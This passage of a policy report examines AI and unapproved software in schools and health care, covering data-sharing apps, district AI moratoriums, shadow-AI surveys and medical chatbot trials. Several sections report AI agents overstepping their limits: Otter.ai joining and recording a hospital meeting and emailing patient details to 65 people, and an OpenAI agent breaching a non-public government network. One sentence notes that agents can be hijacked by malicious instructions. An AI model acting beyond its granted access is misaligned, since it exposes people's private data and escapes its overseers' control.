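The ratings have two weaknesses as a test of vetting. First, they were so strict that any advertising put an app in the worst category, and 96% of the apps shared children's information with other companies, according to THE Journal's *96% of School Apps Send Kids’ Personal Data* (2022), so a district could not easily find a better product. Second, the researchers tested the free public versions, so the results would not have shown the improvement if a contract had made a company turn off data sharing for a district's pupils. This matters only for the five or so licensed apps at a typical school, because pupils got the public versions of the others.

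Apps made for a particular school or district, many of them for announcements and calendars, received the worst rating 89% of the time, compared with 74% for other apps. Closer involvement by a district did not guarantee a safer product either, and parents could not take a district's name on an app as evidence that somebody had checked what it sent.

### AllHere and PowerSchool

The Los Angeles Unified School District hired a start-up called AllHere to build Ed, an AI chatbot for pupils and parents. The district launched Ed at a school event in March 2024, but the platform later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the district had switched off the chatbot. A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the software had sent pupils' personal information to outside companies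 that did not need it, against the district's rules. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and customer list.

Los Angeles had a contract, data rules and far more staff than most districts. If the engineer was right, the district could have discovered the data sharing only by examining what the software transmitted, as Internet Safety Labs did with the apps it tested. The non-profit, which also sells this service, recommends that schools compare products with their data agreements in this way every year. The district could at least switch Ed off for everyone at once, which nobody there could have done if thousands of teachers and parents had signed up separately.

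PowerSchool sells systems that thousands of districts use to store grades, attendance and sometimes medical notes. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen login to enter the company's customer support portal and copy the records. Federal prosecutors said the hacker threatened to release information about more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless the company paid.

A student data agreement can require good security, but signing one does not test whether the company provides it. A district could have asked whether a password alone was enough to enter the support portal. A small district would have had to trust the company's answer, and few districts could realistically have left a system that held all their records. Institutional buying made this breach larger because it put many districts' records behind one company's login. A teacher who pastes a class list into a personal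 account avoids every check, but exposes the data of only about 30 children.

PowerSchool also faces a class action in which the plaintiffs allege that it made money from children's information without parental consent, according to K-12 Dive. A data agreement is better suited to preventing misuse by a vendor than theft by hackers, provided someone checks that the vendor complies.

### ChatGPT for Teachers

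Teachers who sign up for ChatGPT for Teachers on their own use a school email address. Once verified, they name a workspace and tick a box to accept the terms and the student data agreement, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* help page. OpenAI has extended the free period by a year, to June 2028.

The teacher accepts the contract on the school's behalf by ticking the box. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) require teachers to warrant that their school or district has given them all the authorisation they need to do so. The terms also make the school responsible for giving parents any required notices and getting any required permission from them. OpenAI does not ask the school for its agreement during sign-up.

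Many teachers probably lack that authority, just as a hospital doctor may lack the authority to sign a BAA. The legal protection is then doubtful, because FERPA's school-official exception requires the school to control how the company uses pupils' records, and a district can hardly control an account it doesn't know about. The Department of Education's privacy advice centre, PTAC (2016), addresses its guidance on terms that users accept with a click to schools and districts deciding whether to consent.

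Teachers appear to use the product for work that involves pupils' information. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) reports that educators sent about 900,000 messages about report cards and progress reports and 800,000 about lesson planning between January 1 and mid-July 2026. A lesson plan need not mention any child, but a report usually concerns a particular one. The figures do not show how many teachers left out the child's name, and they do not separate teachers who signed up on their own from those whose districts had arranged access.

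OpenAI allows teachers to use the product for "learning assessment" but forbids them to use its output about a person for educational decisions that could materially affect that person. A teacher who asks for help with a pupil's final grade has to work out which rule applies. A district with a working review process would give all its teachers a written answer. The terms limit OpenAI's liability on a free account to $100, where the law allows.

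Anthropic offers a similar free product, Claude for Teachers, to individuals and districts. On the product's help page, Anthropic tells individual teachers not to enter identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to make decisions about that information. Teachers can follow this instruction without interpreting a contract, but nobody checks whether they do.

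Districts can regain control in a way that hospitals can't with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Because teachers use their school email addresses, a district can ask OpenAI for control of its email domain. According to OpenAI's setup instructions, OpenAI can then direct staff to the district's workspace and close off other teacher workspaces under that domain. Administrators can also take over an existing account and see what is in it. But the district has to know about this option, and it can't control a teacher's ordinary personal ChatGPT account.

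By August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 100 school organisations, with over 300,000 educators and staff between them. It had also signed a standard data agreement covering 16 states, so districts there could adopt its product without negotiating their own. When the product launched, Adeel Khan, founder of the competing company MagicSchool, complained that it lacked privacy agreements for each district and didn't let districts see enough of how teachers used it, according to Columbia Gorge News. The new agreement partly addresses the first complaint, although every district gets much the same terms.

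Small districts may gain the most from this, since few could negotiate with OpenAI alone, and one well-drafted contract is better than hundreds that nobody has read closely. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, also negotiated an agreement with Microsoft that bars the company from training AI models on student or teacher data, apart from some safety-related data (Education Week, 2026). Both agreements are substitute checks on privacy, but neither covers whether a lesson is accurate or suits the pupils.

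OpenAI has also taken over some of the training. More than 1,600 teachers and school leaders joined its workshops in the summer of 2026, and 93% of participants in the first workshops said they left with something they could reuse. A district trainer might spend more time on when to avoid the product.

### What the New York and Los Angeles restrictions can reach

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City announced a one-year moratorium through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 children, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). High schools may allow limited use for subjects such as AI literacy, and pupils who have disabilities or are learning English may keep their assistive technology, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for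 teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). The rules also stop teachers from using AI to grade work.

The Los Angeles school district now uses software to block all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets it gives to pupils, according to Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The announcement surprised parents and members of the school board. A month later, LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions from experts and pupils.

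| Where AI is used | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Banned up to eighth grade, limited in high school | Blocked on pupils' district devices |
| Homework on a district laptop | Covered by the same rules | Blocked |
| Homework on a pupil's own phone or computer | No practical control | No practical control |
| A teacher grading at home with a personal account | Forbidden but hard to detect | Outside the block on pupils' devices |

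Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that pupils can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at home. The children most affected may be those whose only computer belongs to the district. A pupil with a phone and a personal account loses little access, but when pupils get homework help that way instead, the district's filters don't apply and teachers are less likely to notice a problem. How much use has moved to personal accounts is unknown. The same accounts also give children access to companion chatbots, which no school chose for them.

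Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023, before either district imposed its AI moratorium (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

A year without AI in class could still be useful if the districts use it to review products. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York City's teachers' union, wants teachers with AI training to examine the materials before the city considers lifting its moratorium, according to Education Week. Their review would be local validation by people who know the pupils. Without it, the city will have little more evidence of its own when it faces the same decision in September 2027.

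### What the tutoring trials can show

A teacher's supervision may make AI more useful to pupils, and pupils who use AI without going through a school lose that supervision. Two randomised trials from 2026 offer some evidence. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that pupils' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after they used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led sessions. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind estimated the gain at more than a year of typical progress, and the strongest students gained most.

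In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied an AI tutor built into Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They found small gains from Khan Academy with the tutor, similar to those without it. Students seldom used the tutor, although it was on the page where they were working.

The teachers may have made the difference, since a teacher who leads the session can make sure that pupils use the tutor at all. But the trials took place in different countries with different products, and neither compared teacher-led and independent use of the same tutor. The gain in Sierra Leone therefore cannot be credited to the tutor or the teachers separately.

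The Tennessee result also does not prove that the tutor fails to help students who use it. If, to take invented numbers, one student in ten used a tutor regularly and gained 0.26 standard deviations while the others gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.026, which would be hard to detect in a trial of 18 schools. Low use is still a useful finding for a district deciding what to buy, because approving and buying a product achieves little if students ignore it.

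Neither trial can show what happens when pupils use AI at home without supervision. These pupils chose the product themselves, so they may use it far more than the students in Tennessee did, and they may want something different from it. A school tutor can offer a hint when a pupil asks for the answer, while a general chatbot will often write the whole essay. A pupil could then get better homework marks while learning less, and a teacher who sees only the homework might mistake the better marks for progress.

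A trial of home use would also be hard to run. Researchers can withhold a school's new AI tutor from a comparison group, but they can't stop those pupils from using chatbots that anyone can open on a phone. They could instead give some families guidance on using a chatbot for homework, let others use it as they like, and test both groups of children in class without AI. That would measure the value of guidance, the part of the school's role that parents could most easily take on.

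## What unapproved software at work shows about bypassed review

Long before ChatGPT existed, employees used software that their organisations had not approved. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works from 2000 to 2018 on software that staff or departments obtain for themselves, secretly or openly. One survey it cites found that 80% of employees used software their IT department had not approved. Most of the reasons for bypassing review have nothing to do with AI.

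### Why staff used unapproved software before chatbots

Poor official systems appear as an explanation in 41% of the works, and so does a failure by IT departments and the rest of the organisation to understand each other's needs. IT departments that took too long to respond are mentioned in 21%. These percentages count publications, so they may not match how often each motive occurs.

In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) summarises earlier research on companies, which found that other employees know the risks and break the rules anyway. The paper found almost no research on unapproved technology in schools and universities.

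Unapproved software often helped. A third of the works mention higher productivity and a quarter mention innovation. In one company, employees built a web platform that helped sales staff and engineers with construction drawings, order schedules and calculations. The most common complaint, also in a third of the works, was about security and privacy. Other complaints were about inconsistent data, duplicated work and tools that only one employee knew how to maintain.

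The people who choose a tool may also miss its dangers. In one study, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. Doctors who adopt an AI tool on their own are in a similar position to the business managers, with no IT specialist to review their choice.

An organisation can also lose records it is legally required to keep. Starting in 2021, US financial regulators fined JPMorgan and dozens of other firms for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent by text and WhatsApp. The apps had worked as intended, and some of the employees were supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules.

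*Leaving the shadow* used 35 interviews to trace what happened to 27 unapproved systems. Once organisations discovered them, they shut some down, replaced others, handed some to the IT department and let the original users keep running the rest openly. Of these outcomes, handing the system to IT is the closest to what Mount Sinai did when it linked OpenEvidence to its patient records.

### How many health workers use unapproved AI

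Three US surveys of unapproved AI in health care produced headline figures of 17%, 58% and 72%. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells medical reference products, commissioned an online survey in which 40% of respondents had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% had used one. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports the 58% figure, from a survey by the research firm Black Book. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) covers a survey commissioned by the security company Imprivata.

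| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 256 health care providers and 262 administrators | People who had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised | 17% |
| Black Book, published December 2025 | 136 front-line staff | People who had used a generic AI tool, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, for work in the past month | 58% |
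| Imprivata, published September 2026 | 250 leaders responsible for AI strategy or identity security | Leaders who said AI agents were deployed without IT approval, at least occasionally | 72% |

Black Book's 58% is higher than Wolters Kluwer's figure partly because it includes people who use approved generic tools, such as a nurse whose hospital pays for Copilot. The sample was also only 136 people. Even if Black Book had chosen them at random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 66%.

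Imprivata's 72% is a share of organisations, and a single unapproved tool is enough for an organisation to be included. Suppose 1% of staff have deployed an AI agent without approval, independently of one another. The chance that an organisation with *n* staff has at least one such agent is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which reaches 72% at 127 staff. Nearly every large hospital would be included, even though 99% of its staff had not deployed an unapproved agent.

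The 17% could well be too low, because it depends on people knowing the rules and admitting they broke them. Only 29% of the providers and 17% of the administrators in that survey were aware of their organisation's main AI policies. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

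Fierce Healthcare's headline figure of 57% adds the 40% who had encountered an unauthorised tool to the 17% who had used one. The sum is correct only if nobody was in both groups, but anyone who has used a tool has also encountered it.

The most worrying claim from the Wolters Kluwer survey is that one in ten respondents had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. That would be about 52 of the 518 respondents, but only about 38 providers had used an unauthorised tool for any purpose. The rest would have to be administrators, at least 14 of them, which is possible because some administrators may also be clinicians. If the figure instead means one in ten of those who had used an unauthorised tool, it describes about nine people.

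Black Book's data on privacy is more useful. Among staff who used shadow AI, 17% said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they rarely did but that it might slip through. If these were the same people who had used a generic tool in the past month, the two groups total about 35 people. That is too few for a national estimate, but enough to suggest that telling staff to leave out patients' names does not always work.

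The sponsors have an interest in how readers interpret the results. Wolters Kluwer's *Operating in the dark*, which presents the survey on the company's website, quotes the chief executive of its health division saying that clinicians should use only purpose-built AI systems trained on expert-validated evidence. The company sells such a system. Imprivata sells software that controls what AI agents can access in hospitals. Sponsorship can influence which questions a survey includes and which result becomes the headline, though it does not make the answers false. A headline about 72% of organisations is more alarming but less accurate than "Agents are sometimes deployed without IT approval" would have been.

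Petersson and Holmén (2026), a Swedish study with no product to promote, analysed what physicians wrote about their use of unauthorised AI tools. The comments came from a survey answered by 357 physicians, about 64% of those invited. Physicians described asking AI for a second opinion on rare cases or possible diagnoses, as they might ask a colleague. They also used it for paperwork, for keeping up with research and out of curiosity. The study does not estimate how many used it for each reason.

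Petersson and Holmén define "unauthorised" by European medical device law, which requires a formal safety assessment before anyone uses a tool for clinical purposes. ChatGPT had not had one, so using it for a diagnosis would count as unauthorised even if a hospital had permitted it.

The study appeared in July 2026, but the physicians answered between December 2023 and January 2024. The models they used are long out of date, so their answers are little evidence of how well today's tools work. But physicians were already consulting general chatbots about diagnoses when OpenEvidence had hardly any users and ChatGPT for Clinicians was more than two years away, so products made for individual clinicians did not create this habit. For a doctor who would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot, a clinical product with an optional privacy contract may be an improvement, even though no hospital has reviewed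 either.

### How an AI tool joined an Ontario hospital's meeting

In September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter.ai recorded a meeting at a Canadian hospital that had never approved it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes the incident in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), based mostly on the hospital's own account.

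A physician had joined the invitation list for hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, using his personal email address. Hospital policy forbade this. When he left the hospital in June 2023, the organiser did not take him off the list. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that closing his hospital email account did not stop the invitations, which went to his personal address.

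In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, which still contained the link to the meeting. On September 23 Otter joined the meeting without him. It recorded the doctors discussing seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment, then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation list.

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
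|---|---|
| The physician joined the list with a personal address | Sending invitations only to hospital accounts |
| He stayed on the list after he left | Removing departing staff from calendar invitations |
| He connected Otter to his own calendar | Nothing the hospital controlled |
| Otter entered the meeting | A virtual lobby where the host admits each participant |
| Otter recorded patients' details | Checking the participant list before discussing patients |
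| Otter emailed 65 people | A tool that asks its user before sending anything |
| Otter may have kept the recording | A direct request from the hospital to delete it |

An AI committee's review of Otter would not have prevented this, because the hospital had not approved the tool and the person who installed it no longer worked there. The most effective checks were routine ones that would also have kept out a human eavesdropper. The commissioner's office recommended a mandatory lobby for meetings about patients and an audit of how the hospital removes access when staff leave.

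Some of the hospital's remedies would not have stopped this breach. The hospital blocked AI transcription tools on its network, but the block applies only to people on site, and the physician had installed Otter on a personal device more than a year after leaving. The hospital also added AI to its privacy training, but new training for current staff would not have reached him. He had completed the training in 2021 and 2022, when it did not mention AI.

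The hospital found out only because Otter emailed its summary to everyone. If Otter had emailed only the physician, it might have kept joining the meetings unnoticed.

The hospital's procedures helped with the clean-up, which a doctor in solo practice would have had to handle alone. Staff cancelled Otter's invitation and asked all 65 people to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. On December 17, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died, so it sent a copy of the letter to one patient's estate trustee and put a copy in the other patient's record.

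The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond, and the hospital did not contact Otter directly. The commissioner's office said it should have. With an approved supplier, the hospital could have relied on a contract that required deletion.

### Agents that act with a doctor's permissions

Scassa describes Otter as an AI agent that attended the meeting in the physician's place, although it only recorded, summarised and sent an email. Newer agents can run commands, change files and operate other software. Canale and Soulis point out that these agents have the same permissions as the person who runs them.

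An unapproved AI agent can expose more data than an unapproved chatbot. A doctor who pastes one patient's notes into a chatbot exposes only those notes, but if the same doctor gives an agent access to the hospital's record system, the agent may be able to open every record the doctor can. The hospital's logs might then show only the doctor's name, which would make it hard for investigators to tell the agent's actions from the doctor's.

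*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports warnings that agents with broad access could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders. An outsider could also take control of a doctor's agent by feeding it malicious instructions and use it to search for sensitive information, even if the doctor did nothing wrong after installing it. Hospitals can limit the damage by giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, but IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the organisations it studied secured accounts belonging to software rather than people.

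Agents can also create more unapproved software, because they write scripts and set up automated tasks that keep running. Canale and Soulis argue that the total grows exponentially if these tools create new ones faster than the organisation retires them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 such tools and that every ten of them lead to one new tool each month. If the hospital retires 5% a month, it will have about 180 after a year. If it retires 15% a month, it will have about 54. It can deliberately retire only the tools it has found, so an accurate inventory matters more than it did when a person had to install each tool.

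Canale and Soulis argue that this growth could happen, but they did not measure it. Evidence on how common unapproved agents are is mixed. TechTarget reports that 28% of the organisations in Imprivata's survey had deployed AI agents and 44% were running pilots or trials. Together that is 72%, so unapproved deployment was apparently about as common as any use of agents.

In contrast, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of unapproved agents in interviews with leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff used public chatbots interactively and stayed involved in the work. The two studies cover different sectors and were run by people with different interests, but they share a weakness, because leaders can report only the agents they know about.

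An AI agent can also harm an organisation whose staff did not choose it. Bettelheim describes how an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in mid-2026 breached non-public parts of an Australian government network that held information on the country's universal health programme. Reviewing the software that officials used would not have kept the agent out. As in Ontario, the relevant protection was control over who and what could get in.

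### Whether unapproved AI makes data breaches more expensive

IBM publishes a widely quoted estimate of what shadow AI costs. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at a record $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The research firm Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it.

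Shadow AI incidents affected 43% of these organisations, up from 20% in the previous year's study, and breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). If the averages cover the same organisations, the cost for the other 57% can be worked out:

(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 4.69

Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $700,000 more than other breaches. IBM did not compare organisations that were otherwise alike, so we cannot tell whether shadow AI caused the difference. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger, hold more customer data or have more complicated systems, any of which could make a breach more expensive.

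The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, gives reason to suspect that something like this is happening. It estimated how much each of 30 factors was associated with higher or lower breach costs.

| Factor in the 2025 edition | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Shadow AI | $200,321 |
| Adoption of AI tools | $193,511 |
| Security system complexity | $207,914 |
| High level of shadow AI, compared with little or none | $670,000 |

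Adopting AI tools was associated with almost the same extra cost as shadow AI. If the lack of approval were the main problem, shadow AI should have had a clearly higher cost. More likely, both figures partly reflect organisations that use a lot of software. The table also shows that the added cost of shadow AI in the 2025 edition could be put at either $200,000 or $670,000, depending on the comparison.

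IBM acknowledges that its sample was not scientific, that it cannot calculate margins of error and that factors it did not measure might explain the results. It draws a new sample each year. The rise from 20% to 43% could reflect more shadow AI, a different mix of companies or security teams that had started looking for it. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the data cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, which would require knowing how many organisations without a breach also had shadow AI.

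The health care figures are especially weak. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the industry's average breach cost as $6.64 million, down 10.5% in a year. But health care made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. If the 2026 sample was similar, one or two unusual breaches could account for the whole change.

The 2025 edition also covered only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. That range would exclude both the Ontario breach, which involved seven patients, and the theft of tens of millions of pupils' records from PowerSchool. Small leaks through personal accounts may be the most common kind of harm from shadow AI, but an average like IBM's cannot measure their cost.

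### What reduces unapproved use

Organisations usually respond to shadow AI with bans, monitoring, training or an approved alternative. Evidence about which of these works best is limited. Only five of the 107 works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed used experiments, while 56 relied on case interviews.

The best evidence for a ban comes from one of the 27 Australian organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied. Its leaders were the only ones who had seen no shadow AI, and they credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Leaders at the other organisations described widespread use, with some estimates as high as 80% or 90% of staff, and one admitted to using it for a technical report. But blocking tools on the office network can lead staff to use them on personal phones, where leaders are less likely to see it.

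Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban leaves almost as much risk as the ordinary level of control. That result depends on the model's assumption about how many people obey. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban is usually unreasonable because it discourages staff and gives up the benefits, but may make sense for critical processes or in heavily regulated businesses. A hospital could follow this advice by banning unapproved agents from its record system while allowing chatbots for questions that involve no patient data.

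**Monitoring and training.** Black Book found that front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use shadow AI every week. Of the 136 staff surveyed, 39% used generic tools weekly. If half of the 136 worked at organisations with mature governance, about 32% would be weekly users there and 46% elsewhere, a difference of nine people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Organisations with mature governance may also have offered better approved tools, so monitoring and rules might not be the reason for the lower use.

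Training should help employees who break rules by accident. It may do less for those who already understand the risk, since Klotz and colleagues report that greater awareness does not necessarily reduce use. Monitoring can at least show an organisation which tools its staff prefer, but ComplexDiscovery reports that only 29% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34% a year earlier.

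**Approved alternatives.** A good approved tool deals with the most common complaint in the older research, that official systems do not do what staff need. The physicians in Petersson and Holmén's study likewise described using AI to make up for gaps in their hospitals' systems. But staff at the Australian organisations kept using shadow AI after approved tools arrived. In the survey of 48,000 people, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided, so at least 12% used both.

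Klotz and colleagues also cite a study in which people who used unapproved systems rated the official one as useful as their colleagues did, so improving it might not have stopped them from using the others. None of this shows that approved tools fail to reduce unapproved use. Such use could fall by half and still persist, and the available studies did not measure it before and after approved tools were introduced.

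A health system could test whether providing an approved chatbot changes how often staff use public ones. It could give the approved chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its departments a few months before the rest. It could then compare how often staff in each half visited public chatbots through the hospital's network, and survey them anonymously about chatbot use on their phones. Random selection would make differences in staff or workload unlikely to explain the result.

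Even a large fall in shadow AI would not prove that patients were safer, because a hospital could eliminate it by approving every tool its staff already use, without examining any of them.

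## What happens when consumers use AI with no institution between

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has only the answer and their own judgement, whereas an employee who uses an unapproved AI tool still has colleagues, records and general safety rules that may catch a mistake. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing health chatbots, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Chatbots may therefore have influenced that decision for about 13% of US adults.

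### What a professional adds

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who tells a chatbot about vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, but the first message mentions neither. Vomiting after a missed injection suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A triage nurse would normally ask about long-term illnesses and medicines before recommending rest and dry toast.

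In July 2026 the researchers tested this case and three others on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. All three first replies to "chest hurt" began with emergency warnings, so the replies were more cautious when the patient sounded more worried.

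Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice. After that, no first reply gave home-care advice too early, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The researchers chose the four cases to demonstrate the problem, so the counts do not measure how often it happens to real patients.

Diagnosis depends heavily on good questions. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough for doctors to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients. Software can ask many of the questions doctors ask. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do.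 The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information and were about 28% more accurate on average.

The chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health care provider that researchers could compare with the lists. The study did not measure whether participants' health improved.

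Professionals also do things that do not depend on conversation. A doctor can press on a painful abdomen, refuse to prescribe a drug, schedule a follow-up visit and leave a record for the next doctor. Chatbots can do a little of this. The models that Hua and colleagues tested objected to a patient's unsafe plan, such as sleeping off the symptoms, in eight of nine conversations. None of the 12 ordinary conversations contained a structured summary that the patient could read to a clinician, but 10 did once the researchers added their instruction. A developer could therefore supply part of the missing record with a similar instruction, though the patient would still have to take it to a clinician.

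### Why drug warnings go to the doctor

US law has long treated products differently when a professional stands between the maker and the public. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The doctor knows the patient and can work out what the warning means for them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm, traces the idea to a 1948 New York case and the phrase to a 1966 case. Courts recognised exceptions where doctors arguably played a smaller part, chiefly mass immunisation and family planning, according to FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*.

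The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999) added an exception for advertising. The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. The women who sued said that Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning any dangers or side effects. Their complaints included severe side effects and scarring from the implant's removal. The lower courts dismissed their claims because Wyeth had warned the doctors.

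The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to two. It identified four reasons for the doctrine: protecting the relationship between doctor and patient, the absence of any need for the patient's informed consent, the drug maker's inability to communicate with patients, and the complexity of the subject. Advertising to patients undermined all four; for example, a company that advertises a contraceptive in *Glamour* can communicate with the women who might use it.

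The exception is limited. Warnings that comply with FDA rules are presumed adequate, although a patient can try to rebut that presumption. The doctor also keeps a separate duty to warn, so a jury may have to divide responsibility between the company and the doctor. The dissenting judges thought that New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the doctrine and that the court should not change it. Courts in other states have mostly declined to follow New Jersey.

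Norplant's users at least had to see a doctor to get the implant. People can use a consumer chatbot without seeing one, so the developer no longer has a reason to warn somebody else instead of the user. The developer can tell users that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but a particular patient won't learn from a general warning that the skipped insulin matters.

### What doctors did when patients asked for a drug

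Patients can also influence professionals. For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors posing as patients to 152 family doctors and general internists in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know when the actors would come, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. Across the 298 visits, the actors described either major depression or adjustment disorder (distress after a stressful event), for which there is less reason to prescribe an antidepressant. In each visit, the actor asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, asked about medication in general or made no request.

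| Actor's request | Major depression: given an antidepressant | Major depression: acceptable initial care | Adjustment disorder: given an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 56% | 10% |
| A particular brand | 53% | 90% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 98% | 39% |

Care counted as acceptable if the actor got an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. Any antidepressant prescription for major depression met that standard, so part of the improvement was automatic. Even so, 44% of the actors who described major depression without making a request got none of the three, so a professional who waits for the patient to raise the subject can miss a serious illness.

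The requests also led to prescriptions of doubtful value. For adjustment disorder, asking for a brand raised the prescribing rate by 45 percentage points. For major depression, it raised the rate of acceptable care by 34 points. If one extra patient with acceptable care offset one extra prescription for adjustment disorder, brand requests would do more good than harm only when at least 57% of the people making them had major depression. For general requests, the figure would be 41%. The two outcomes are unlikely to matter equally, but the calculation shows why the same advertisement can help one group of patients and harm another.

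General requests also made doctors more likely to evaluate the actor thoroughly for depression and to ask about suicide, according to deGier (2006), in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's suggestion is in a similar position, so a chatbot that encourages someone to ask a doctor about depression may do more good than one that recommends a particular drug.

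### Medical chatbots with and without people

People can fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to give it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the UK public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

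| Who assessed the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People using search tools | Over 40% | No worse than people using the models |

The percentages come mostly from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, which also reports that small differences in wording could change a chatbot's advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the headache began.

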